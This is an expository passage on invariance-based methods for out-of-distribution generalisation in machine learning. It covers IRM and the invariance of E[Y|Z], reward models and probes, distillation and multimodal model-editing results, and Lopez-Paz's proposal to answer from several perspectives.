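Waterbirds, a collection of images of land birds and water birds, contains a strong correlation shift. In its training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, land or water. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, trained a network with an objective that makes the representation of each class compact and separates the classes. On test images with the opposite background, the network correctly identified 57% of land birds and only 11% of water birds.

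Zhou and colleagues then added a form of invariance to their objective by requiring the same solution to be optimal in every training environment. They prove that a representation based only on an unstable feature can meet this requirement and still fail almost completely when the feature's relation to the label reverses. Unlike invariance of E[Y|Z], their requirement concerns only how the representation is arranged, not the label. Invariance of E[Y|Z] would rule out the feature if, like X2, it had different error rates in the training environments.

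### What are Y and Z in a language model?

The condition is easiest to apply to language models that predict a single label. A *reward model* predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. Length is a spurious feature, and a reward model that relies on it will misjudge answers in the second dataset. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts, for instance, whether a statement is true. If statements with a score of 0.9 are true 90% of the time in one collection but 60% in another, the score violates the condition. In both cases, measuring E[Y|Z] requires only labelled data from several sources.

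Text generation fits the condition less well. Here Y is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and Z is usually the model's hidden state (the list of numbers it has computed from the text so far).

Cheng et al. applied invariance methods to *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the worked solutions of a larger one. Their environments are four subjects: mathematics, medicine, law and science. GPT-4.5 rewrote each problem for all four subjects while keeping its logical structure, and LLaMA-2-7B learned from the solutions. Their method compares the gradients from the four versions for each weight in the network, and shrinks the update where they disagree. Average accuracy over three runs on unfamiliar kinds of problems was as follows:

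| Training method | ARB (advanced reasoning) | LogiQA 2.0 (logic) | ReClor (reading and logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| V-REx | 69.8% | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| Four versions of each problem, plain averaging | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Four versions, shrinking conflicting updates | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% |

IRM improved on ordinary fine-tuning by two to four percentage points, and it did so on a fourth benchmark as well. But averaging the gradients from the four versions of each problem did better than IRM and accounted for roughly two thirds of the full method's gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from the rewritten problems. The evaluation also had to keep all versions of a problem together, in either the training data or the test data. When Cheng et al. allowed versions of the same problem in both, measured accuracy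 rose by about ten points.

Cheng et al. measured how much the hidden states differ between the four versions of a problem, not E[Y|Z]. Their method reduced this spread from 0.142 to 0.031. Reducing the spread is closer to matching Z across environments than to keeping E[Y|Z] the same, and the two goals can conflict. If Z contained only a problem's logical structure, the distribution of the next token given Z would differ between environments, because a medical solution and a legal one use different vocabulary.

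*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty like IRM's in *model editing*, which corrects particular facts in a trained model without retraining all of it. The environments are combinations of image and text in the prompt rather than a fixed list of data sources, and Y is the answer to the prompt. A successful edit should change the answer to the original question and rephrased versions of it, but leave unrelated answers alone.

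They added their method to four existing editors and tested it on two models that process images and text. Most scores rose by a few percentage points, but some fell. With the editor UniKE on the model BLIP2-OPT, success on rephrased questions rose from 87.2% to 89.3%. With WISE on MiniGPT-4, the share of unrelated image questions whose answers stayed the same rose from 52% to 62%, but success on rephrased questions fell from 100% to 97.5%. The gains were often larger after ten edits in a row. For example, UniKE's success on rephrased questions rose from 76.6% to 81.3%.

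These gains do not show that the invariance penalty itself helps with rephrased questions. The method also includes a term that matches the hidden states for the original and rephrased prompts. Without that term, UniKE's success on rephrased questions was 86.6%, slightly lower than for UniKE alone. Su and colleagues use the invariance condition to motivate their penalty but do not test whether E[Y|Z] is the same across prompts.

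### Seeking answers that survive a change of context

Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the originators of IRM, now takes a different approach and concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that there was only limited evidence that IRM was better than ERM. One reason Lopez-Paz gives is that researchers had to rely on approximations such as IRMv1. Another is that a label such as "cow" provides too few bits of information to determine which mechanism a network has learned. Language models produce long answers that may include their reasoning, which could make unstable mechanisms easier to detect.

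Lopez-Paz argues that the probability a language model assigns to a statement is a poor guide to its truth. If the training data repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model would assign that statement a high probability. People would reject it because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers contradict it. Lopez-Paz proposes treating different sources or perspectives as environments and keeping only what they have in common.

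Lopez-Paz proposes that the model first list perspectives that could change the answer to a question, then answer from each one and extract what the answers share. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. The final answer could also serve as training data. This proposal varies the context, whereas self-consistency, an existing technique, repeats the same question in one context and takes a majority vote.

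The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it tests something weaker than the invariance condition. It checks whether the answers agree, but E[Y|Z] also involves the correct label, so a model that gives the same wrong answer from every perspective would pass. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that different prompts to one model are not independent sources and cannot expose errors that run through its whole training data. Finding those requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments. With too many perspectives, the only common answer may be too vague to be useful. Inspecting the reasoning helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

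The main objection Lopez-Paz considers is the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that a model with enough data would observe every correlation in every environment and so would not need an explicit invariance principle. The results of Cheng et al. give this view some support, since varied training problems helped more than the IRM penalty did.

But more data alone is not enough. In the two-bit example, suppose 90% of the data come from an environment where X2 is wrong 10% of the time, and the rest from one where it is wrong 90% of the time. In the pooled data X2 is wrong 18% of the time, so ERM still relies on it more than on X1, however many examples there are. X2 stops being predictive only when the two environments contribute equal amounts of data.

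A large model may also recognise the environment from its input and learn a separate rule for each one. In this example, it could follow X2 in the first environment and reverse it in the second, which would be more accurate than using X1 in either environment. Reddy and colleagues similarly argue that relations specific to an environment are useful when hidden confounders change. This strategy requires training data from environments similar to the new one. In reply to the scaling hypothesis, Lopez-Paz argues that the world keeps producing new environments, so some of a model's use will always fall outside its training distribution.
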